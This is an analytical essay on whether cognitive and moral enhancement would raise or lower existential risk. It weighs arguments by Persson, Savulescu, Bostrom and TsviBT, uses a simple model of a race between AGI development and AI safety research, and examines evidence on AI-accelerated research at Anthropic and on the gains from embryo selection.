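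Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, go further and argue that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of enhancement. They give the example of Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his mental life has not gone well, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wise person can't be wicked. If they are right, making people wise would also make them morally better. Carter and Gordon also argue that, on one prominent theory of emotions, improving people's moral emotions would mean improving their thinking. The theory holds that emotions are judgements, so being angry with someone just is judging that they have wronged you.

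This may be right about wisdom, but the proposed treatments would raise IQ, and people with high IQs can still be wicked. Carter and Gordon can say that such a treatment is not full cognitive enhancement, but it would still help a poisoner. Their practical advice is more useful than their definition. They suggest dropping the labels and asking what each treatment would improve, whether it would make people treat each other better or worse, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely. A programme to add iodine to salt would do well on those questions, but a 50-point IQ gain for anyone who wanted it would be much harder to judge.

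### Should cognitive enhancement wait?

Improving people's motives first might reduce the danger from smart people with bad motives. But Fenton argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that moral enhancement by drugs or genes would need major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might make possible. Stopping research to avoid arming a malevolent minority could therefore also prevent the moral enhancement proposed as a cure.

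Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue science. They compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. The gain is small, they argued, because our quality of life is already high. Fenton replies that many people don't have a high quality of life, and that those struggling with disease or failing crops have a great deal to gain. This is a good objection to the lottery comparison, but it concerns welfare, and someone worried only about extinction could accept it and still want to slow science down.

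Her other argument does concern survival. She says refusing enhancement has its own dangers, because smarter scientists, economists and politicians might deal with threats that would otherwise destroy us. Her example is climate change, which she says people will almost certainly not solve without new forms of cognitive enhancement. That claim was too strong, because ordinary researchers and manufacturers have made solar power and batteries far cheaper since 2010. Still, the general point holds, and Harris makes it too, adding asteroids and new diseases. He also counts the people who would die of ordinary illnesses during the wait.

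Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked anyone to wait. They want moral enhancement urgently, so it would make no sense for them to delay the science that could produce it. They say people can pursue both and steer some of the faster research towards moral enhancement. This avoids the contradiction but gives up much of the original warning. If both proceed together, cognitive enhancement may well arrive first, and they admit that moral enhancement could take too long.

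*Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Gordon and Ragonese, 2022) proposes giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once they had developed a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first. The first stage seems fairly safe, since enhancing 100 researchers could add at most 1% to a pool of 10,000 capable people. The second stage would require every country to enforce the condition, including countries that wanted an advantage over their rivals. The condition also suits drugs and implants better than embryo selection, since an embryo can't consent and the parents' good character would not guarantee the child's.

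In *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm* (2013), Rakić would allow cognitive enhancement only where it leads to moral enhancement, and would leave people free to refuse it. His examples include adding iodine to salt where diets lack it, which raises intelligence and serves a moral purpose. A student who took a stimulant to beat classmates would not qualify.

These examples show a weakness in the rule. Giving children iodine is an excellent idea, but it does not make them kinder. Rakić uses the term "moral enhancement" broadly enough to cover it because the people who provide it have a good purpose. The malevolent-minority argument is about the motives of the people who receive the enhancement, so a rule about the providers' motives does not address it.

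Rakić's insistence on free choice creates a further difficulty, because the people who want to do harm may refuse moral enhancement. Suppose 99% of people take a safe treatment that removes any wish to commit mass murder. A 3% yearly risk falls to 0.03% if the people who refuse are no more malevolent than anyone else, but stays at 3% if everyone who wants to commit mass murder refuses. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, which would solve this problem in theory. But a government with the power to alter everyone's motives would itself be a serious danger, especially if its leaders exempted themselves.

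Harris objects to compulsion because he thinks goodness is worthless unless people are free to be bad. Persson and Savulescu reply that a decent person who could never bring herself to commit murder is no less free than someone who is tempted. That seems right, but it does not show that a government may force other people to become like her.

### Malice and error

People can also cause a catastrophe without meaning to. The Slate essay calls deliberate destruction "agential terror" and accidental destruction "agential error", and argues that cognitive enhancement would do more to prevent error than terror. People with higher IQs tend to be healthier and live longer, perhaps partly because avoiding illness and injury takes foresight. Harris thinks that carelessness and stupidity may be more likely than evil to cause a disaster, and that moral enhancement would do little about either. Persson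 and Savulescu accept that error is also a danger, and say they concentrated on malice to make the case for moral enhancement.

Intelligence probably does more to prevent mistakes than malice, since nobody wants to make a mistake. But the health evidence is about risks that people mostly run themselves, and wealth may account for part of it. Smarter people may also attempt more dangerous things. If enhanced researchers made half as many mistakes per experiment but ran three times as many hazardous experiments, accidents would rise by half. Well-meaning AI developers may be the most important example.

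Even if enhancement halved the risk from error, total risk could rise or fall. Suppose the yearly risk from malice rises from 1% to 3%, as in the earlier example with no improvement in defence. Halving the risk from error would offset those 2 percentage points only if that risk started at 4% or more. Someone who thinks accidents are the main danger therefore has more reason to favour enhancement than someone who mainly fears terrorists.

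### Has intelligence made the world more dangerous already?

In *If Only We Were Smarter!*, Torres (2010) doubts that more intelligence would solve problems that intelligence created, and suggests, not entirely seriously, that we might copy the sea squirt, which eats its own brain. As our ancestors evolved larger brains, they made better tools, and large animals died out in many of the places they reached. Species are now disappearing at roughly 100 times the natural rate. IQ scores and people's power to destroy themselves both rose during the twentieth century. Torres mentions expert estimates of a 25% to 50% chance that humanity will wipe itself out within a century.

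The estimates are educated guesses. People did need a certain level of intelligence to create these dangers, but we can't infer much from that about what another 5 or 50 IQ points would do now. Intelligence alone also doesn't explain the timing. Human brains had reached about their present size long before anyone farmed, yet people acquired the means to destroy civilisation only in the last hundred years. Most of what changed in between was accumulated knowledge, which would keep growing and reaching more people even if nobody ever became any smarter.

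## Would advanced AI or AI safety research speed up more?

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people should try to influence the order in which discoveries arrive, because some make people safer and others put them in danger. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

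A common objection is that someone will eventually invent everything that can be invented, so steering research is futile. Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. He also notes that people almost never raise this objection to more research funding, although it would apply equally well.

If everything sped up equally, including childhoods, elections and wars, the same events would happen in the same order and the outcome would be the same. Cognitive enhancement can change the outcome only by speeding up some things more than others. Bostrom supposes that it would speed up technology and large changes in society, while everyday life went on at its usual pace.

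### State risks and step risks

A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, so the total danger grows with time, as it does for a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet within a sniper's range. Asteroids and nuclear war between rival states are state risks. A step risk comes with a particular transition and ends when the transition does. Crossing a minefield is an example, because running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks creating a superintelligent AI might be a step risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also treats the two separately, and calls step risk "transition risk".

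Faster progress lowers a state risk if it gets people out of the dangerous situation sooner. Speed affects a step risk mainly by changing how well prepared people are. Bostrom judged present state risks to be low, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might leave people much better prepared for AI. Suppose creating superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and ten more years of preparation would cut this to 15%. The delay would then improve the overall chance of survival unless all the other risks totaled more than about 0.6% a year.

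Kenzi Amodei, replying in *Superintelligence 27*, suspects that the other risks are higher than Bostrom assumed. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of another civilisation, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did. That leaves other disasters, perhaps ones nobody has thought of, which could strike during a delay. The argument is ingenious but very indirect. Nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin, so the obstacle may well be behind us. A commenter added that the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

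Cognitive enhancement would give people less time to prepare for AI but help them use that time better. Whether this reduces the risk overall depends on what they have to learn. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Countries might need decades of experience to learn to avoid war, and greater intelligence might not speed up that learning much. In that case, enhancement would only "burn the fuse faster" by bringing the weapon sooner.

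He thinks controlling a superintelligent AI is a different sort of problem, because it calls for foresight and theory, and nobody can practise on a real one. If enhancement sped up AI development and work on control by the same factor, people would have less time before the transition, but they would have made just as much progress on control by then, and they would be smarter when they had to apply it.

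Bostrom gives two reasons to expect even more progress than that. First, AI developers can make up for a lack of insight with trial and error. This is much less useful for control, so work on control should depend more on exceptional ability. Second, more intelligent people are more likely to see that the problem exists. He tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable with respect to AI risk. TsviBT likewise argues that someone who merely wants to build a powerful AI can fail and try again many times, but someone who needs the first one to be safe can't.

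Enhancement at least adds understanding, an advantage that other things that accelerate AI lack. Bostrom thinks faster computers, for example, are probably harmful because they let developers build powerful systems by brute force, with less understanding of how they work. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from a university seminar, lists the objection that enhancement could itself be a path to superintelligence. This was not Bostrom's main worry, because he expected the most radical forms of superintelligence to be machines.

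His conclusion depends on the assumption that limited thinking ability slows work on controlling AI more than it slows AI development. He gave reasons for believing this, but no measurements.

### A model of the race

Suppose that a share p of the time a project takes is limited by thinking. The rest goes on things that cleverness can't hurry, such as building data centres or waiting for a vote. If people think k times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

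1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If 40% of the time a project takes is spent thinking, doubling the speed of thought makes the project 1.25 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

Suppose that, without enhancement, developers would build AGI in 20 years, researchers would learn how to make it safe in 30, and governments would agree on effective regulation in 15. All the numbers here are invented.

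| | Share limited by thinking | Years without enhancement | Years if thinking is 2× as fast | Years if thinking is 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 40% | 20 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Safety research | 90% | 30 | 16.5 | 12 |
| Regulation | 10% | 15 | 14.25 | 14 |

Safety research gains most in both cases, as Bostrom would expect, but if people think twice as fast, safety research still finishes six months after AGI. If the first unsafe AGI is fatal, doubling the speed of thinking only brings the catastrophe forward from year 20 to year 16. Safety research finishes before AGI once thinking is more than about 2.1 times as fast, and at three times it finishes more than two years earlier.

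The smaller gain could still be valuable if somebody also slowed AGI down. Without enhancement, developers would have to pause for ten years to let safety research catch up, but six months would be enough if people thought twice as fast. This is one reason to combine enhancement with a pause, as Yudkowsky and TsviBT both want to do.

Regulation's lead over AGI, meanwhile, shrinks from five years to 21 months, and then to eight months. If thinking became more than 4.3 times as fast, AGI would arrive before the regulation. The same intervention can therefore help the technical solution while undermining the political one, so someone who relies on regulation rather than research may reasonably dislike it.

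If we swap the shares, so that thinking limits 90% of AGI development and 40% of safety research, the result reverses. When thinking is twice as fast, AGI arrives in 11 years and safety research takes 24. When thinking is three times as fast, AGI arrives in 8 years and safety research takes 22. Safety research therefore finishes 13 or 14 years after AGI arrives, rather than 10 years after without enhancement. Regulation comes too late in both cases. If the two shares are equal, safety research takes one and a half times as long as AGI, however fast anyone thinks.

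Doubling the speed of thinking in a whole field would take a lot of enhancement. In the earlier examples, 15 extra IQ points raised a researcher's output by 20% or 100%. At those rates, 50 extra points would multiply it by about 1.8 or about 10. If a tenth of the researchers in every field had those 50 points, each field's total output of thinking would rise by 8% in the first case and 91% in the second. Neither increase would put safety research ahead of AGI, even with the favourable shares. This calculation assumes that ten ordinary researchers are as good as one who does ten times as much. If some safety problems are too hard for anyone now alive, a few exceptional people could matter far more to safety research than this calculation allows for.

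### Why AI development might gain more

TsviBT wants enhancement to go ahead, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he gives several reasons to think that AI development would benefit more than alignment. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

He divides capabilities research roughly into large-scale research ("Red") and exploratory research ("Blue"). Large-scale researchers apply much more money and computing power to ideas that already work. At any given moment, they are the people most likely to set off a runaway improvement in AI. Exploratory researchers look for new ideas, and they do more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

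Enhancement would directly help exploratory research most, because a shortage of difficult ideas holds it back. Exploratory research is also harder to regulate than large-scale research. A government can detect a huge data centre by its chips, electricity use and heat, but exploratory researchers may need only ordinary computers and people to talk to. In the model, 40% might be a fair guess for large-scale research, while the share for exploratory research could be as high as the 90% assumed for safety research.

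Large-scale AI research would also gain from its high salaries and prestige, and it has already attracted many talented people despite public warnings about the danger. Enhanced children would grow up with the same warnings and incentives. AI companies have the money and organisation to recruit them, and might work faster if they feared that enhanced people would replace or stop them. Countries without access to enhancement might also hurry, for fear that rivals with access would overtake them.

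TsviBT also thinks that adding brainpower to alignment research yields relatively little progress. Capabilities researchers have systems that partly work, so they can try many improvements and quickly see which ones help. A new training method may work with dozens of existing designs, and advances in computer hardware, neuroscience and mathematics often help too. Alignment researchers more often make progress by discovering why an approach can't work. TsviBT compares this to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that whole classes of proof strategy must fail. A newcomer has to understand most of those failures before choosing a direction, so the work is hard to divide among many people.

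That argument counts more against some kinds of enhancement than others. If solving a problem takes ten ideas, each depending on the one before, ten times as many researchers may not solve it any sooner, but researchers who have each idea in half the time will solve it twice as fast. This fits TsviBT's suspicion that alignment research benefits mostly from extremely smart people.

Bostrom and TsviBT make much the same observation, that AI developers can learn by experiment while alignment researchers mostly have to think. Bostrom infers that better thinkers would help alignment more. The objection is that thinking may be the only way to make progress on alignment and still be slow, so smarter people would not necessarily solve it much faster. Suppose enhanced people are three times as fast at the thinking that AGI requires, but only one and a half times as fast at the thinking that safety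 requires. With the original shares, AGI takes 14.7 years and safety research takes 21.

A plan to build a safe AGI before anyone builds an unsafe one faces a further difficulty. The safe project needs most of the same advances as the unsafe one, plus the safety work, and speeding up both projects equally does not change which one finishes first.

### Why regulation would lag

Passing laws against dangerous AI research takes a lot of explaining and persuasion. Politicians have to understand the problem, find time for it and negotiate with other countries. Most people now alive would not receive much enhancement, so they would not do any of this faster. TsviBT fears that AI developers could outpace regulators altogether, as tax evaders and film pirates often outpace enforcement.

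In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each recipient. The mismatch would remain if enhanced people did the design work instead. Chan and colleagues expect defenders to keep up better in cybersecurity, where much of the work on both sides is digital.

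TsviBT argues that most people don't want anyone to build AGI, and that widely available enhancement would make this majority better at restraining the minority who try. A technology available only to a few, by contrast, would help those few escape control. Widespread enhancement could give regulators better arguments and better ways to detect violations. It would do less to speed up international negotiations, since even a brilliant negotiator has to wait for other countries to decide.

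### Would smarter developers stop?

Enhancement might also persuade some developers to stop building AGI. Most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, so TsviBT argues that they would stop if they understood that AGI would kill them. Someone familiar with exponential growth can be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a new disease. A more intelligent developer might likewise see how an AI could escape control before any accident happened.

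He admits that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks they find it harder when a danger feels concrete. A virus is invisible, yet anyone who understands infection would recoil from a needle that had just been in an HIV-positive patient's arm. Greater understanding might make the danger of AGI feel just as immediate.

He also argues that enhancement could weaken morale among AI developers. Today they can tell themselves that their critics don't understand AI. That would be harder if there were many people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were, and nearly all of those people said that AGI must not be built. Some enhanced people would still join AI companies, but developers might find it harder to persuade recruits, or themselves, that the work was acceptable.

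In the model, safety research could catch up with AGI if a small share of AGI researchers changed their minds about their work and left. When thinking is twice as fast and the original shares apply, AGI arrives only six months before safety research is finished. The two would finish together if about one in nine AGI researchers left and nobody replaced them. With the shares swapped, about three in five would have to leave. But AI companies can usually afford to replace people, and the replacements might be less worried about safety than those who left.

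There is already some evidence of how developers act when they see a danger. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, warn that automating AI research could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Pachocki and Clark both work for companies that are automating it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI developers to slow down in September 2026. In November, outside researchers estimated that his company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

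These people may think the danger is much smaller than TsviBT does, and Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, not just his own company. A developer who expects competitors to continue can understand the risk and still carry on. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. Understanding the risk seems to have made some leaders more willing to accept a collective slowdown, but it has not made them stop on their own.

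The warnings have also come from eminent people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks, co-wrote the paper with Chan and others. If prestige and expertise were enough to intimidate developers, their warnings should have had more effect. TsviBT can reply that two famous critics are not a near-unanimous consensus of people much smarter than the developers. Nobody has seen such a consensus, so his prediction remains untested.

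A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argued that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI, even though the subject is now famous. The commenter concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This is weak evidence, because many of those people may disagree about the risk or have other jobs they enjoy. TsviBT called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He guessed that he would still value enhancement highly, along with finding ways to improve other traits.

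### Researchers or computing power

How much AI development depends on researchers' thinking is partly an empirical question. If AI companies mainly lack computing power, smarter researchers would not speed them up much, which would strengthen the case for enhancement. If they mainly lack good researchers, enhancement would make AGI arrive sooner.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose over this period while the price of computing fell sharply, so if the two are easy to swap, the companies should have shifted heavily towards computing power. Economists measure this ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, more of one input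 can largely make up for a lack of the other. When it is close to 0, extra researchers are almost useless without extra computing power.

Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. In their second model, useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest AI systems, so each experiment becomes more expensive as the systems grow. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

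The two results have very different implications for enhancement. Suppose that researchers and computing power now contribute equally, and that researchers become three times as productive while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, total research effort rises about 1.9-fold. In the earlier example, AGI would then take about 10.5 years instead of 20 and arrive before safety research is finished, at 12 years. With an elasticity of zero, research effort does not rise, so AGI still takes 20 years and safety research is finished eight years earlier.

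We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially bad for the second model, because it means the number of large experiments never changed. The first model's result is also insecure. Whitfill and Wu say their results hold up under other methods, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the first model's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

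They also treated all researchers as equally able. A more able researcher might save computing power by designing a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some results for large systems from much smaller ones, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, a shortage of computing power would slow enhanced researchers less than it would slow a larger number of ordinary ones.

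Chan and colleagues also reviewed other estimates, which use a model in which the quality of AI software, A, grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ is how strongly progress responds to labour, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If labour is constant, the time needed to reach any given quality is proportional to 1/E^λ, so doubling labour would make progress 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as fast. It would be strange for twice the labour to produce more than twice the speed. Computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that bigger computers made possible.

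Other limits would also slow enhanced researchers. A large training run can take three months or more, and the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Developers have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and programming, where an AI can generate attempts and a computer can check them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiments could hold back AI progress, but omits that possibility from its model and leaves it for future research.

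### What happened at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, while stressing how uncertain that number was.

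This is the closest thing to an experiment in giving an AI company more brainpower, and we can use it to check the model's 40% value for p. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking can speed up a project by a factor of no more than 1/(1 − p), so p must be at least 44%. Applying the same 80% share to METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives a minimum of 19%, and applying it to the upper figure of 3 gives 62%. The true value would be higher because AI assistance did not make thinking infinitely fast. If a 1.8-fold speedup came from tripling the speed of thinking, p would be 67%. With that value, in the example where everyone thinks three times as fast, AGI would arrive in about 11 years, just ahead of safety research.

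The comparison with enhancement is loose, because AI assistants write code and run experiments around the clock, which people couldn't do even with higher IQs. METR's main measure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Still, the finding makes it hard to believe that AI companies have too little computing power to benefit from more thinking.

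METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. If both the twelvefold figure and the 1.8-fold speed-up were right, p would be about 48%.

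Nobody has made a comparable measurement for safety research, so we can't check the 90%. Chan and colleagues mention an AI system that found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. This shows that some safety work can go faster, but that problem may not be typical of the work that depends on new theory.

### When AI does the research

The balance could change again as AI takes over more of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if AI can do only some of the work, a shortage of human labour could hold back the whole process. Enhanced people would then be exceptionally valuable to AI companies, because each hour they spent on the remaining work would keep many AI systems usefully busy. For anyone worried about AGI, this would be a bad time for the companies to hire them.

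Once AI development was fully automated, enhanced people would hardly affect its speed. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. A few thousand geniuses would add very little to the work of millions of AI researchers, but they might still be useful for safety, because nobody yet has a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. They would have to work quickly, since Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared.

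## Could enhanced people arrive in time?

The enhanced researchers in these calculations do not exist yet. Parents can already buy one method of enhancement, embryo selection, but the gains are small.

### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors collect several eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. The embryos are full siblings with different mixtures of their parents' genes, so their polygenic scores differ. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, work out its score and tell the parents which one scored highest. Compared with picking an embryo at random, picking the top scorer should raise the child's IQ by an average of about

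15 × i × √(R²/2)

points. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains. We halve it because full siblings vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do. The last term, i, depends only on the number of embryos. It is how many standard deviations above average we should expect the highest of n random draws from a normal curve to be: 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

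If R² is 0.15, the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of √(0.15/2) × 15, or about 4.1 points. The best of ten should be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, or about 6 points. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated that common genetic variants explain about 33% of the variation in current test scores. Selecting the best of ten with a genetic score that captured all of that 33% would therefore gain about 9 points.

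| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.15 | R² = 0.19 | R² = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. A couple with 1,000 embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten.

These are averages, and any one family could be disappointed, because siblings' IQs differ for many reasons that the score doesn't capture. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, even with ten embryos and an R² of 0.19, there is about a 30% chance that the selected child would have a lower IQ than a sibling picked at random.

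### What companies sell

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) predicted that embryo selection by itself would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. It said the effects could become very large if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Twelve years later, the genetic scores used to rank embryos have improved a lot, but no clinic can offer human eggs made from stem cells.

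In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 points with ten. By 2025 the company Herasight was advertising gains of 6 points with five embryos and up to 9 points with more, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which discloses a conflict of interest. A 6-point gain from five embryos implies a polygenic score with an R² of about 0.24. With the same score, a couple would need about 15 embryos to gain 9 points.

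In September 2026 a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, announced a gain of 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But without the test, parents would get an average embryo, not the worst one. Nucleus's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The formula gives the same numbers with an R² of 0.19, the accuracy Nucleus reports from tests on siblings.

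The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much more sceptical. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, published in The Infinitesimal, he calculated that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score of this kind would gain only about 6 IQ points. He points out that when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. The scores available when he wrote explained only 4.9% of the variation in IQ within families, and he put the maximum at 14%.

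Nucleus's 19% is above that maximum, but the two figures may not conflict. Nucleus adjusted its figure for noise in the test, which takes only a few minutes. If 60% of the variation in test results reflects ability and the rest is noise, a score that explains 14% of the variation in results explains about 23% of the variation in ability. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care about ability rather than results on a short test, but it makes the advertised gain depend on how well the company estimated the noise.

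Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 adult siblings. This is a good test because a score can appear to work across the population just because it identifies well-off families, and comparing siblings removes most of that error. Nobody has yet checked the predictions against the IQs of children who were selected as embryos. Doing so would take years.

In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. The three-in-ten figure suggests that evidence for an average gain does not show Nucleus can do this. Nucleus said it would appeal, and in December it was still offering predictions of intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has announced a report concluding that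 clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening at all (ASRM, 2025).

### Losses on the way to a birth

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. Branwen puts the median at about five, and Exame's *QI antes do nascimento?* (2026) reports that many couples get only two or three viable ones per cycle. The best embryo may also fail to survive freezing or to implant. Suppose a couple has five embryos, R² is 0.19, and each embryo has an even chance of leading to a birth. The first choice works half the time, with an expected gain of 5.4 points. If it fails, the parents move on to the second choice, which is about 2.3 points above average, and then to the third, which is no better than average. Among couples who have a child, the average gain falls to about 3 points. When Branwen modelled such losses in two groups of real patients, using the best score available in 2016, the gain was 0.39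 points in one and 0.68 in the other.

Parents may also care more about avoiding disease than about raising IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, transcribed on diyhpl.us, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

Nobody who hopes enhancement will solve AI alignment is relying on today's embryo selection. IVF accounted for 2.8% of American births in 2024, or about 100,000 babies. If embryo selection had raised each of those babies' IQs by 3 points, about 120 more children a year would eventually have IQs above 145, on top of the nearly 5,000 a year who would anyway. Britain bans selecting embryos for traits like intelligence.

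### What a large gain would take

Better prediction will not be enough. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62% of the common genetic variation in cognitive ability. If so, a score that captured all of it would have an R² of about 0.31, and selecting among ten embryos would gain 9 points instead of 7.

If scientists could turn skin cells into eggs, couples could choose from more embryos and expect a larger gain. Branwen thinks a couple with hundreds of embryos might gain one or two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 IQ points. With 500 embryos and an R² of 0.19, the formula gives an expected gain of 14 points, just below that range.

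To go much further, scientists would have to repeat the selection. In iterated embryo selection, they would choose the best embryos, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make more embryos, and choose again. Nobody would have to be born between rounds. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. If each round added 7 points, seven rounds would add about 50, although later rounds would probably add less as the embryos became more alike. Branwen guessed that the method was more than ten years away and would cost $1 million to $100 million, and warned that it might not be feasible for decades.

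TsviBT's estimate of 50 points depends on a similar calculation. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, so raising the score by one standard deviation should raise IQ by about a third of one. TsviBT thinks scientists could raise the score by ten standard deviations, which would add about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. If the score explained 4.9% of the variation, as Gusev reports within families, the same increase would add about 33 points. With Nucleus's 19%, it would add about 65. All three figures assume that the genetic effects keep adding up far beyond those in any genome that has ever existed.

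The main obstacle is giving an embryo's DNA the right pattern of chemical marks, which help control which genes are active. An embryo needs this pattern to develop normally, and mistakes could seriously harm a child. TsviBT says scientists don't fully understand the pattern or how to produce it in cells grown and altered in a laboratory. Editing has another problem. A genetic variant can predict intelligence without causing it, and changing such a variant wouldn't raise intelligence.

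Methods that worked on adults would avoid the two-decade wait for enhanced children to grow up. But gene editors are hard to deliver to brain cells and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effects before adulthood. Current brain electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.

It would also be hard to find out which treatments work on adults. Geneticists can compare the genes and abilities of huge numbers of living people, but they have no comparable data on altering adult brains. In a 2026 *FAQ* about whether AGI is coming too soon, TsviBT writes that someone who tried a treatment on a volunteer might wait a year for a single data point. Animal tests could show that a treatment was safe, but hardly that it would make a person better at solving hard problems. He expects that researchers would need many such experiments, one after another, which could take decades.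 But he says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults if one existed, and that he could easily be wrong about which route is faster.

### The children and the forecasts

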